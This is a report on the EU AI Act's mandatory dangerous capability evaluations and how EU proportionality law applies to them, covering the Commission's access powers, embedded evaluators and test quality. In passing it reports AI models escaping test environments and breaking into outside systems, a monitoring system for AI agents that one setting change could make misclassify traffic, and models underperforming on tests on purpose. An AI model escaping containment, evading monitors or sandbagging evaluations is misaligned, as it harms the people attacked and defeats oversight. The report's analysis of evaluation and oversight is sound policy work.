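# Proportionality tests and mandatory dangerous capability evaluations of AI models

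## What the evaluation duties require and what the proportionality test asks

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies first ran these tests voluntarily. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. In this report, an evaluation duty means such a legal requirement.

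An evaluation duty requires a developer to spend money and staff time and give up some secrecy. In the EU, a public measure that imposes such burdens must satisfy the principle of proportionality. It must pursue a legitimate aim, contribute to that aim, go no further than the aim requires, and not burden the developer out of all proportion to the benefit. Constitutional courts in Germany, Canada, South Africa and many other countries apply versions of the same test. The EU could not enforce its evaluation duty until August 2026, so arguments about how the test would apply to it still rely largely on older cases.

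### What an evaluation looks like

Cybench, a public benchmark from 2024, contains 40 exercises from four hacking competitions. In each exercise, the evaluators give the model a computer terminal and a target, for example a web server with a flaw in its login code. The model types commands, reads the output, writes small programs and tries again. The target contains a secret string of characters, the "flag". A model that produces the flag has broken in, so nobody has to judge its reasoning, and the score is the share of exercises it solves. The strongest models now solve nearly all of them, and evaluators have moved on to longer and harder attacks.

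Cybench is a set of agent tasks, in which the model acts through tools and evaluators check what it achieved. Other evaluations consist only of questions. A question set on virology might test whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed, and a script can grade thousands of answers in an hour. Red-teaming is less scripted. Specialists spend days trying to get dangerous output from the model by any means they can think of, including tricks to get past its safeguards, and write up what they found. The human uplift trial is usually the slowest and most expensive kind of evaluation. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that works with the model or a group that has only ordinary resources such as the internet, give both groups the same task, and measure the difference in their results, called the "uplift".

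### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the market, and the Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell there (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is wider and covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security or to society at large, provided the harm can spread at scale.

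Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). This threshold is a proxy that can be wrong in both directions. The provider of a model above it may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

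Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, Article 55(1) applies. Point (a), as worded in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires providers to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which they must document. Point (b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, marketing or using the model. Neither point lists which capabilities to test, how many tests to run or who should run them.

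Most of that detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Measure 3.2 of its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to model evaluations that are at least state of the art for each systemic risk. Among the methods it gives as examples are question sets, task-based evaluations, red-teaming and human uplift studies. It also calls for open-ended testing, to catch abilities that nobody thought to look for. Appendix 3 sets the quality requirements:

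- Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, and other people must be able to reproduce them.
- Evaluators must make a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability (the Code's word is "elicitation"), at a level that matches what a realistic misuser could manage, and must guard against a model that underperforms on purpose.
- Evaluation teams must have the right expertise and enough time, staff and computing power.
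- Independent external evaluators must test the model as well. A provider escapes this only if it can show that the model is as safe as a suitable reference model, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

The Code leaves open who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, held a workshop on the subject and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

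Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A provider that does not sign must still meet the duties in *Article 55*. Unless it complies with a European harmonised standard, the article requires it to show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". The Code therefore affects non-signatories too, because it is the obvious benchmark for whatever they propose instead.

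### What the Commission can do

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out the Commission's powers over model providers. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition, allows the Commission to request the documentation a provider has prepared, including the evaluation records, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

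Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The Office may do this to check compliance, but only where the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do this to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. For that purpose, the Act does not require it to request information first. The European Commission can appoint outside experts and can request access through an API (the interface through which other software calls the model) or by other technical means, including source code. Its implementing regulation of 20 July 2026 requires the Commission to specify the form and conditions of that access in each decision.

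Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It may also request measures to mitigate a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Without such an evaluation, a provider may still offer its own commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can then make binding.

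Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, gives misleading information, ignores a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the amount must be proportionate.

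### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026, though little changed immediately. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

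It used the mildest of those powers three weeks later, on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information". The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

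It is less clear how many companies had to answer those safety questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv reported that figure for the copyright questions, and Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models were among those contacted. She said the Commission had left out certain providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

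The requests followed a run of security incidents at AI laboratories, some involving AI agents that broke into the systems of outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the incidents raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The text can be argued either way, because Article 55(1)(b) includes risks that stem from a model's development, while Article 2(8) exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market. In November the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and the computer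 scientist Stuart Russell, which urges the EU to move on from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to market removal and fines. The groups object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations.

The EU amended the Act between the start of the duties and the start of enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification law of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. The Omnibus appears to have left the evaluation duties unchanged. The Commission's edition of the Act marks Omnibus amendments and shows none in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101,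 and the AI Office was putting questions to providers under Article 55 weeks after the amendments became law. The most relevant changes concern supervision. Recital 31 of the Omnibus, on EUR-Lex, restates the Commission's exclusive competence over general-purpose models and widens the AI Office's competence over the AI systems that companies build on them.

### The proportionality test

Under the proportionality test, a public authority that restricts someone's freedom must first have an aim the law recognises as legitimate, such as public health or security. The restriction must then pass three further steps, and it is unlawful if it fails any of them.

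A measure is **suitable** if it contributes to its aim, even partially, and pursues that aim consistently and systematically. An evaluation that revealed nothing about the risk it was supposed to measure would be unsuitable.

A measure meets the **necessity** requirement if no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. A cheaper alternative that protects the public less therefore does not make the original measure unnecessary.

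**Strict proportionality**, or balancing, requires that the burden not be excessive in relation to the benefit. Even the mildest measure that works can fail this test if its benefit is too small to justify the burden.

The proportionality principle grew out of Prussian police law. The Prussian General Code of 1794 empowered the police to take the "necessary" measures to keep public order and avert danger, and in the late nineteenth century the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court read that word as a limit on police power. In its Kreuzberg judgment of 1882, the court refused to enforce a Berlin police ordinance that capped the height of buildings to protect the view of a monument, because the power to avert danger did not extend to protecting views. In other cases it struck down orders where the police could have dealt with the danger by milder means. The administrative lawyer Fritz Fleiner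 later summed up the principle by saying that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons, a phrase German students still learn.

These cases concerned the police, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the same thinking to parliaments in the Pharmacy judgment of 11 June 1958. Bavaria allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed one and existing pharmacies would not suffer too much. A pharmacist who had been refused a licence complained that this violated the freedom to choose an occupation. The court held that the more a law restricts that freedom, the stronger its justification must be. Rules on how people practise a trade need only reasonable grounds of public interest. A barrier to entry that applicants cannot influence, like Bavaria's, is lawful only to avert demonstrable or highly probable serious dangers to an interest of overriding importance. Bavaria argued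 that too many pharmacies would lead to careless sales of medicines. The court examined that prediction, looked at countries without such limits, found the danger insufficiently probable and declared the rule void. It therefore tested the legislature's forecast of harm as well as comparing means and ends, and someone challenging an evaluation duty would also ask a court to test such a forecast.

The European Court of Justice adopted proportionality as a general principle of EU law from the 1970s onward, and the classic statement of it is *Fedesa* (C-331/88), from 1990. The EU had banned certain hormones in livestock farming, and companies and trade bodies from the veterinary medicines industry challenged the ban with three arguments that closely match the steps of the test. They argued that the ban was unsuitable because nobody could enforce it and it would create a black market, unnecessary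 because information and advice would calm consumers' fears, and excessive because it caused traders heavy losses. The Court agreed that a ban must be appropriate and necessary, that the legislature must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and that the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims. But it upheld the ban, holding that the importance of the objectives could justify even substantial financial losses for some traders. The Court intervenes in such policy choices only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate, a standard discussed in a later section.

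The proportionality principle is now set out in two provisions. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union applies to all EU action, which "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". A protocol to the Treaties adds that burdens on businesses and others must be kept to a minimum and be commensurate with the objective. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, a measure that restricts a Charter right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, be necessary, and genuinely meet an objective of general interest or the need to protect the rights of others. A provider that contests an evaluation duty can rely on both provisions.

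The drafters of the AI Act had proportionality in mind. Mahler (2022), in *Between risk management and proportionality*, studied the Commission's original proposal and concluded that its risk tiers served less to manage risk than to keep the law from covering too much. Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, doubts that the finished Act follows this logic. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that a risk-based law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself, and that the category of general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations, does not fit this approach. The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported that research. His objection has some force against a compute threshold, which measures how much computation went into a model rather than how the model is used, but less against Article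 55, because an evaluation is a way to find out how large each model's risk is.

### What a court may be asked to review

"Is mandatory evaluation proportionate?" can be a question about three different things, and the answer may differ for each.

The proportionality question can be about the legislative duty in Articles 51 and 55, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted. A court would then ask whether it is proportionate to require evaluations from the whole class of providers, and a company would ordinarily not succeed by showing that the tests were useless for its own model. Companies can rarely challenge legislation directly. They usually have to argue that it is invalid in another case, such as a challenge to a Commission decision that applies it or a case in which a national court refers the question to the Court of Justice.

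The proportionality test can also apply to a standard set under the duty. The Commission can amend the compute threshold by delegated act, and it can approve a code of practice by implementing act, which gives the code general validity across the EU. A direct challenge to the Code looks difficult as long as it remains voluntary. A court is more likely to consider it indirectly, when the Commission relies on Appendix 3 to show that a provider's evaluations fell short of the state of the art.

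Proportionality can also be a question about a single decision ordering one evaluation of one model. The company can challenge that decision directly in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The outcome then depends heavily on what the Commission already knew, what it asked for, and what other sources would have given it the same information. If the Commission has also fined the company, Article 101 gives the Court unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

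Suppose the Commission orders a provider to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for a six-week test of its biological capabilities. The provider could argue that no law should impose evaluations on companies like it, that the Code expects more elicitation effort than any safety benefit justifies, or that API access would have been enough in this case. If the last argument succeeds, the order fails, but Article 92 remains in force and the Commission can immediately make a narrower request.

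## Which rights an evaluation duty restricts, and for what aim

Under the Charter, a court tests a measure for proportionality only if the measure restricts a right. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union has no such condition, so a company could argue that an evaluation duty goes further than its aim requires even if the duty restricts none of its rights. That case would be harder to win, though, because EU courts can review a measure more strictly when it seriously interferes with a fundamental right. A provider would therefore name as many restricted rights as it could. A restriction on the freedom to conduct a business is the easiest to establish. Claims about confidentiality and property depend on what outsiders get to see, and a claim about freedom of expression is weak.

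### Freedom to conduct a business

Article 16 of the Charter protects a company's freedom to decide how to use its money, staff and technology. The leading case on what restricts that freedom is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014). Two film companies asked the Austrian courts to make the internet provider UPC Telekabel Wien block its customers' access to a website that offered their films without permission. An appeal court ordered the block but let UPC choose the method. UPC objected that users could get around any block and that some methods cost too much.

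The Court of Justice held that the order restricted UPC's freedom. According to the summary in *CJEU says that blocking orders are OK* (2014), the order obliged UPC to take measures that might be costly, considerably affect how it organised its activities, or require difficult and complex technical solutions. Any one of these is enough, and an evaluation duty can involve all three. A human uplift trial costs money, testing before a release changes the company's schedule, and bringing out a model's full ability in a secure environment is technically difficult. The Commission would do better to defend the interference as justified than to deny it.

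Article 52(1) of the Charter also protects the "essence" of each right, the core that no public aim can justify taking away. The blocking order left that core intact because UPC could choose measures that suited its resources and could escape liability by proving that it had taken all reasonable steps. It would therefore not have to make "unbearable sacrifices". Like that order, Article 55 of the AI Act leaves the choice of tests largely to the provider, and the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. The Court thought it fair to spare UPC such sacrifices partly because UPC had not infringed the copyright itself. That reasoning helps model providers less, because they built the models whose risks they must test.

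When the Commission orders its own evaluation under Article 92, the Commission rather than the provider chooses the means. The provider can still sell its products, however. In *Amazon v Commission*, a challenge to the EU's duties for very large online platforms, the General Court of the European Union (2025) found no threat to the essence of Article 16 for the same reason. *Alemo-Herron* (2013) is a rare case that went the other way. A private company had taken over staff from a London council, and the Court of Justice held that binding the company to later pay deals that it could not help negotiate would endanger the essence of its freedom. An evaluation order does not take a comparable decision away from the provider.

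The European Commission's power to keep a model off the market in urgent cases comes closest to impairing the essence of a right. Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which set out the Commission's procedures for evaluations and fines in July 2026, allows this on a prima facie finding of infringement, before the Commission opens proceedings for a fine. For a company with a single model, this could stop the business for as long as the measure lasts. Because the measure bans sales rather than requiring a test, a court would have to judge it separately from the evaluation duty.

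### Confidentiality, property and expression

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model provider's trade secrets can include its training methods, source code, unreleased results and model weights. Two Charter rights are relevant here.

Article 7 protects private life, home and communications, and the EU courts extend some of that protection to companies. In *Varec* (2008), the Court of Justice linked the protection of business secrets to the right to private life. A provider that has to show secret material to outsiders therefore has a good claim that the duty interferes with Article 7, but it has almost none if it only tests its own model and keeps the results. The essence of the right should be safe as long as only a small group of people sees the material and has to keep it secret, but it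 might not be if the provider were ordered to publish the model's weights.

Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. The claim is weaker here because a provider that gives evaluators access still owns its model and can go on selling it. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited such claims further in *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013). Sky, a pay-television company, held exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League football, but EU law required it to let the public broadcaster ORF show short news extracts and to charge no more than the cost of giving access. The Court held that Sky could not rely on Article 17 because it had bought its rights after the EU adopted that rule. It also accepted the limit on Sky's freedom to conduct a business, since the legislature could give priority to the public's access to information.

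The Commission could similarly argue that providers which trained their models after the AI Act became law in 2024 knew that the Act included access powers. The analogy is imperfect because Sky wanted to keep its exclusive position, whereas a model provider wants to keep a secret. Sky's football rights still had value after ORF showed extracts, but leaked weights may lose most of theirs. The strength of the property claim therefore depends mainly on how likely a leak is.

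Article 11, on freedom of expression, is the weakest basis for a challenge. A provider could argue that a model's answers are a form of expression, or that a duty to report test results forces it to speak. But an evaluation does not stop the provider from publishing anything, and a confidential report to a regulator has little to do with the public debate that Article 11 mainly protects. The claim would be stronger if the law made providers publish warnings in their own name, although the Court of Justice gives legislatures more room to restrict commercial speech than political speech.

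### How far evaluators can reach into a company

Article 2(2) of the implementing regulation specifies the access the Commission may request when it evaluates a model, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It does not rank these types of access or define "internal access". The table orders the types of access roughly by how much the provider could lose.

| Form of evaluation | What outsiders get | What the provider stands to lose |
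|---|---|---|
| Provider tests its own model | Only the results it must report | Money, staff time and computing power |
| Access through an API | The model's answers | Control over how outsiders test the model |
| Internal access | For example, unreleased versions and staff tools | Secrets about future products |
| Source code | The programs that train or run the model | Methods a competitor could copy |
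| Model weights | The trained model itself | Most of the value of the training, if a copy leaks |
| Hosting infrastructure | The machines on which the model runs | Security and reliability of a service that customers use |

The ranking can change with how access is arranged. Evaluators who examine weights on the provider's computers and cannot copy them may expose the provider less than a contractor who takes source code off-site.

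Every restriction of a Charter right must have a basis in law, and an implementing regulation may fill in the details of an EU law but may not extend it. A provider could therefore argue that access to weights and hosting infrastructure goes beyond what Article 92(3) allows, but the argument looks weak. Article 92(3) allows "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and "including" shows that source code is only an example.

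Article 2 also limits the Commission. The regulation's preamble gives proportionality as one reason why each decision must specify the form and conditions of access. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The provider must in turn ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum connection speeds.

Under Article 2(3), the Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging that would record what its evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train the model to do well on them. The UK's AI Security Institute wanted similar protection for its voluntary tests, and *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives non-logging as an example of how evaluators can protect their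 work. But providers also use logs to detect theft and reconstruct incidents, so without them a provider has to trust outside evaluators with a valuable model while being less able to monitor what they do.

When the Commission assesses whether an outside expert is independent, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, maintain security protocols and keep professional secrets. The provider may object to an expert but cannot veto one.

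Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by a provider must tell the Commission if they see its confidential case file and then join a company in the same market within three years of the investigation. The regulation contains no such rule for the Commission's own evaluators after their appointment ends, although they may have seen the model's weights.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

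The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The law firm CMS, in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), pointed to the draft's extensive access powers and advised providers to prepare early. It noted that companies would have at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The final text gives them at least 21 days and keeps the 50-page limit.

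The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wanted the access powers kept and extended. In the institute's response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) called the logging power "a welcome and proportionate addition", because providers could otherwise watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour. He also asked the Commission to make clear that evaluators can use a version of the model without its safety measures, which shows what the model can do before the provider restrains it. The final regulation does not mention such versions, but the Commission may request the same access as a provider's employees, who can often use them.

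Uuk had more success on the independence of experts. He objected that the draft did not require experts to declare conflicts of interest, and the final text does. It also allows the Commission to dismiss an expert who is no longer independent or who fails to protect secrets, though Uuk wanted dismissal to be mandatory when an expert's independence was compromised. The Commission did not adopt his proposal to bar experts from working for any model provider for 12 months after their appointment, which would have protected providers' secrets as well as the public.

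### Evaluators inside the company

Some proposals from late 2026 go further and would put evaluators in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically on site. Two have taken place so far, both with the company's agreement. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, investigating how its models had escaped from a test environment and broken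 into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators could not query the model involved.

Supporters argue that ordinary testing comes too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

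A company that invites evaluators in has no proportionality claim, because no public authority is restricting its rights. If a law made the visits compulsory, the company could also invoke the protection of business premises, which European courts derive from the right to respect for the home, though it is weaker than the protection of private homes. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may also overhear unrelated matters, that their findings may cause legal trouble, and that visits take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. They suggest borrowing remedies from banking, where European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access, and some US examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. They also argue that sensitive material is safer if evaluators access it on site rather than over the internet. An embedded evaluator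 may therefore disrupt a company more than someone who receives a copy of its weights, but with a smaller risk of theft.

The conditions proposed for these visits would add to the interference if they became law. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees. Evaluators would publish their findings, and companies would have a limited time to redact them, on only a few grounds such as intellectual property and security.

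The AI Office has taken up the idea of embedding evaluators with providers. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on how much access embedded evaluators should have, how long they should stay and when a provider may delay publication. The workshop will also discuss the "state of the art" in embedded evaluations, which matters legally because Article 55 requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art. If embedding became standard practice, the Commission could argue that the Act already requires it. Providers would reply that Article 55 covers model evaluations and does not clearly require them to give evaluators access to their offices.

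Hungary would go further still. In October it published a discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who could join the development and testing of advanced models and slow or stop those they consider dangerous. A power to stop development would restrict a company's freedom far more than any test. Hungary's science minister, Zoltán Tanács, said on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough (Bede 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

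### The aim of the duty

A restriction of a Charter right must also serve an aim that the EU recognises. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, and a court would accept preventing any of these harms as a legitimate aim. How these aims fit with the internal market is a harder question, because the Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the market works better.

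Article 114 supports laws that remove obstacles to trade, but it is not a general power to protect health or safety. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on items such as parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade. In 2002 it confirmed that health can be a decisive factor in a law that removes obstacles to trade. Evaluation duties fit that pattern because member states might otherwise each demand their own tests of the same model.

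The internal market explains why there should be one rule for the whole EU, but not why the rule should be strict. To assess that, a court would look at the protective aim. The Court of Justice did so in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), on a directive requiring telecoms companies to store data about their customers' communications. The EU had presented the directive as harmonisation, but the Court treated the fight against serious crime as its real objective. It accepted that the stored data were useful to investigators but annulled the directive because it went further than strictly necessary. An evaluation duty has a similar structure, since companies must produce information now so that someone can prevent harm later.

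An evaluation duty may aim to obtain information about a risk or to prevent the harm itself. Article 55 refers to both aims, as it requires adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Suppose a provider finds that its new model can help an amateur make a nerve agent. The test has then achieved the first aim, but it does not help prevent poisonings until the provider adds safeguards or delays the release, or an authority steps in.

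A regulator that claims only an informational aim will therefore find it easier to show that the duty is suitable, but will have more trouble when the court weighs benefit against burden, because information that nobody acts on has little value. A protective aim has a much larger possible benefit and can justify a heavier burden, but the regulator must explain how a test result leads to a safer model. The Commission's best course is probably to claim both aims and rely on its powers under Article 93 to link them. A reassuring result is also valuable because it can spare a provider unnecessary safeguards.

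The aim also limits individual orders, because Article 2(2) of the implementing regulation ties access to the objectives of the evaluation. If the Commission only wants to check that a provider ran the tests it reported, it will struggle to justify a demand for the weights. If it suspects that a model deliberately does badly on tests, it has a better case for looking inside it. Even full access to a model may not reveal the choices a provider made in testing it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured the dangerous capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, so that a model that declined to help would not look incapable. She argues that the AI Office should require companies to identify such judgements as choices. If the Commission wants to know why a provider judged its model safe, it may have to ask about those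 choices as well as the model.

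## Suitability: whether an evaluation reveals the risk

Suitability is easy to show, because a measure need not achieve its aim alone. But a measure with an obvious gap can still fail the test, because the authority must also pursue the aim consistently and systematically.

Austria's rules on dental clinics failed for this reason. Opening an independent outpatient clinic required authorisation, which the provinces gave only if the population needed another one. Hartlauer, a German company, applied to open dental clinics in Vienna and in Wels, Upper Austria. Both provinces refused because existing dentists already met the demand. Austria defended the rule as a way to plan medical care and protect the finances of its social security system. In *Hartlauer* (C-169/07), the Court of Justice (2009) pointed out that new group practices needed no such authorisation, although they could affect planning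 in the same way. The Court also criticised how the provinces measured need. Vienna counted patients per dentist but never fixed or announced the number that would decide a case, and Upper Austria asked local dentists, who were the clinic's potential competitors.

A model provider could make all of these arguments. A model below the compute threshold may escape evaluation despite having the same abilities as one above it, much as group practices escaped authorisation. This argument gets stronger if the Commission never uses its power to designate such models. Article 55 also does not define which results count as dangerous. Vienna similarly set no number of patients per dentist for judging need, although a clinic needed permission to open and a model provider does not. An evaluator with ties to a rival would have a conflict of interest like that of the dentists in Upper Austria, but the independence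 rules in the implementing regulation address this. However, *Hartlauer* concerned a national law, and the Court usually gives the EU legislature more discretion.

An unreliable method can also be suitable. In the Court of Justice's *Michael Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (2013), a German citizen who wanted a passport without giving his fingerprints argued that fingerprint checks often accept the wrong person and reject the right one. The Court held that the method did not have to be wholly reliable, as long as it made border guards significantly less likely to accept an unauthorised person. A false mismatch did little harm, because it only led to a closer check. The Court reasoned similarly about stored communications data in *Digital Rights Ireland*. Criminals could use services that the directive did not cover, which made the data less useful but did not make the measure unsuitable.

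In both cases the Court compared the measure with what would happen without it. An evaluation can therefore miss some dangerous models and still be suitable, as long as providers and regulators know more than they would without it.

### Informational value and the four criteria

The AI Office held workshops on how to apply proportionality to model evaluations, and found no scientifically grounded method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), researchers who began working together after a workshop in April 2025 then wrote a paper proposing criteria. Eleven of its 22 authors worked for the Commission, nine of them in the AI Office, and the others came mainly from universities, research institutes and organisations that build evaluations. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper binds neither the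 Commission nor a court. A provider could still quote it against the AI Office, whose staff helped write the criteria.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, propose measuring an evaluation's effectiveness by its informational value, meaning how much it reveals about the risk it is meant to assess. An informative evaluation has to account for how people will access the model and how its output could lead to harm. The paper gives four criteria for judging informational value.

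An evaluation should be **realistic**, meaning that it reflects the conditions in which the harm would occur. A test of hacking ability, for example, should include incomplete information and unfamiliar system configurations. According to *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), Meta's safety test of Llama 3 fell short of this standard. Meta measured how readily the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for people removing its safeguards, which they can do cheaply with some extra training.

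An evaluation should also be **sensitive**, so that a more capable model gets a visibly different score. Tests that are too easy or too hard fail this criterion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That test can no longer show whether the next model is better. The model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

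A **specific** evaluation measures something that matters for the risk being assessed. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, shows the limits of three common scores. A knowledge quiz overstates the risk if the model has learned hazardous facts but refuses to share them. The refusal rate can understate it, because a model that refuses most requests may give usable help on the few it answers. A score for the harmfulness of answers covers only the requests the model answered.

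Finally, the evaluation should be **rigorous**, meaning that it follows the rules of good measurement. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model took the same test of difficult science questions ten times and its scores varied noticeably. They also note that rephrasing the questions can change a result substantially. A provider that ran a test once, with one wording, would not know how much the score depended on the wording or on chance.

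Mougan and colleagues treat these criteria as matters of degree and would decide case by case how far an evaluation must meet each one. They set a low bar in their example, which covers three tests of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In their view, it is arguably enough that a test is sufficiently realistic and specific and that nothing yet suggests it lacks sensitivity or rigour. The last condition may not hold for long, because a test can lose its sensitivity within months.

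### How quickly cyber tests wear out

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has one of the best public records of what such evaluations reveal. No model solved any of its expert-level exercises, which work like those in Cybench, before April 2025. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them a year later.

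Because such exercises test one skill at a time, the institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version of Mythos finished in six of ten attempts, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports, and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. In April the institute had already warned that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models.

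The AI Security Institute built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weak point for the model to find. The institute expected it to last, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in during all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra during all 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

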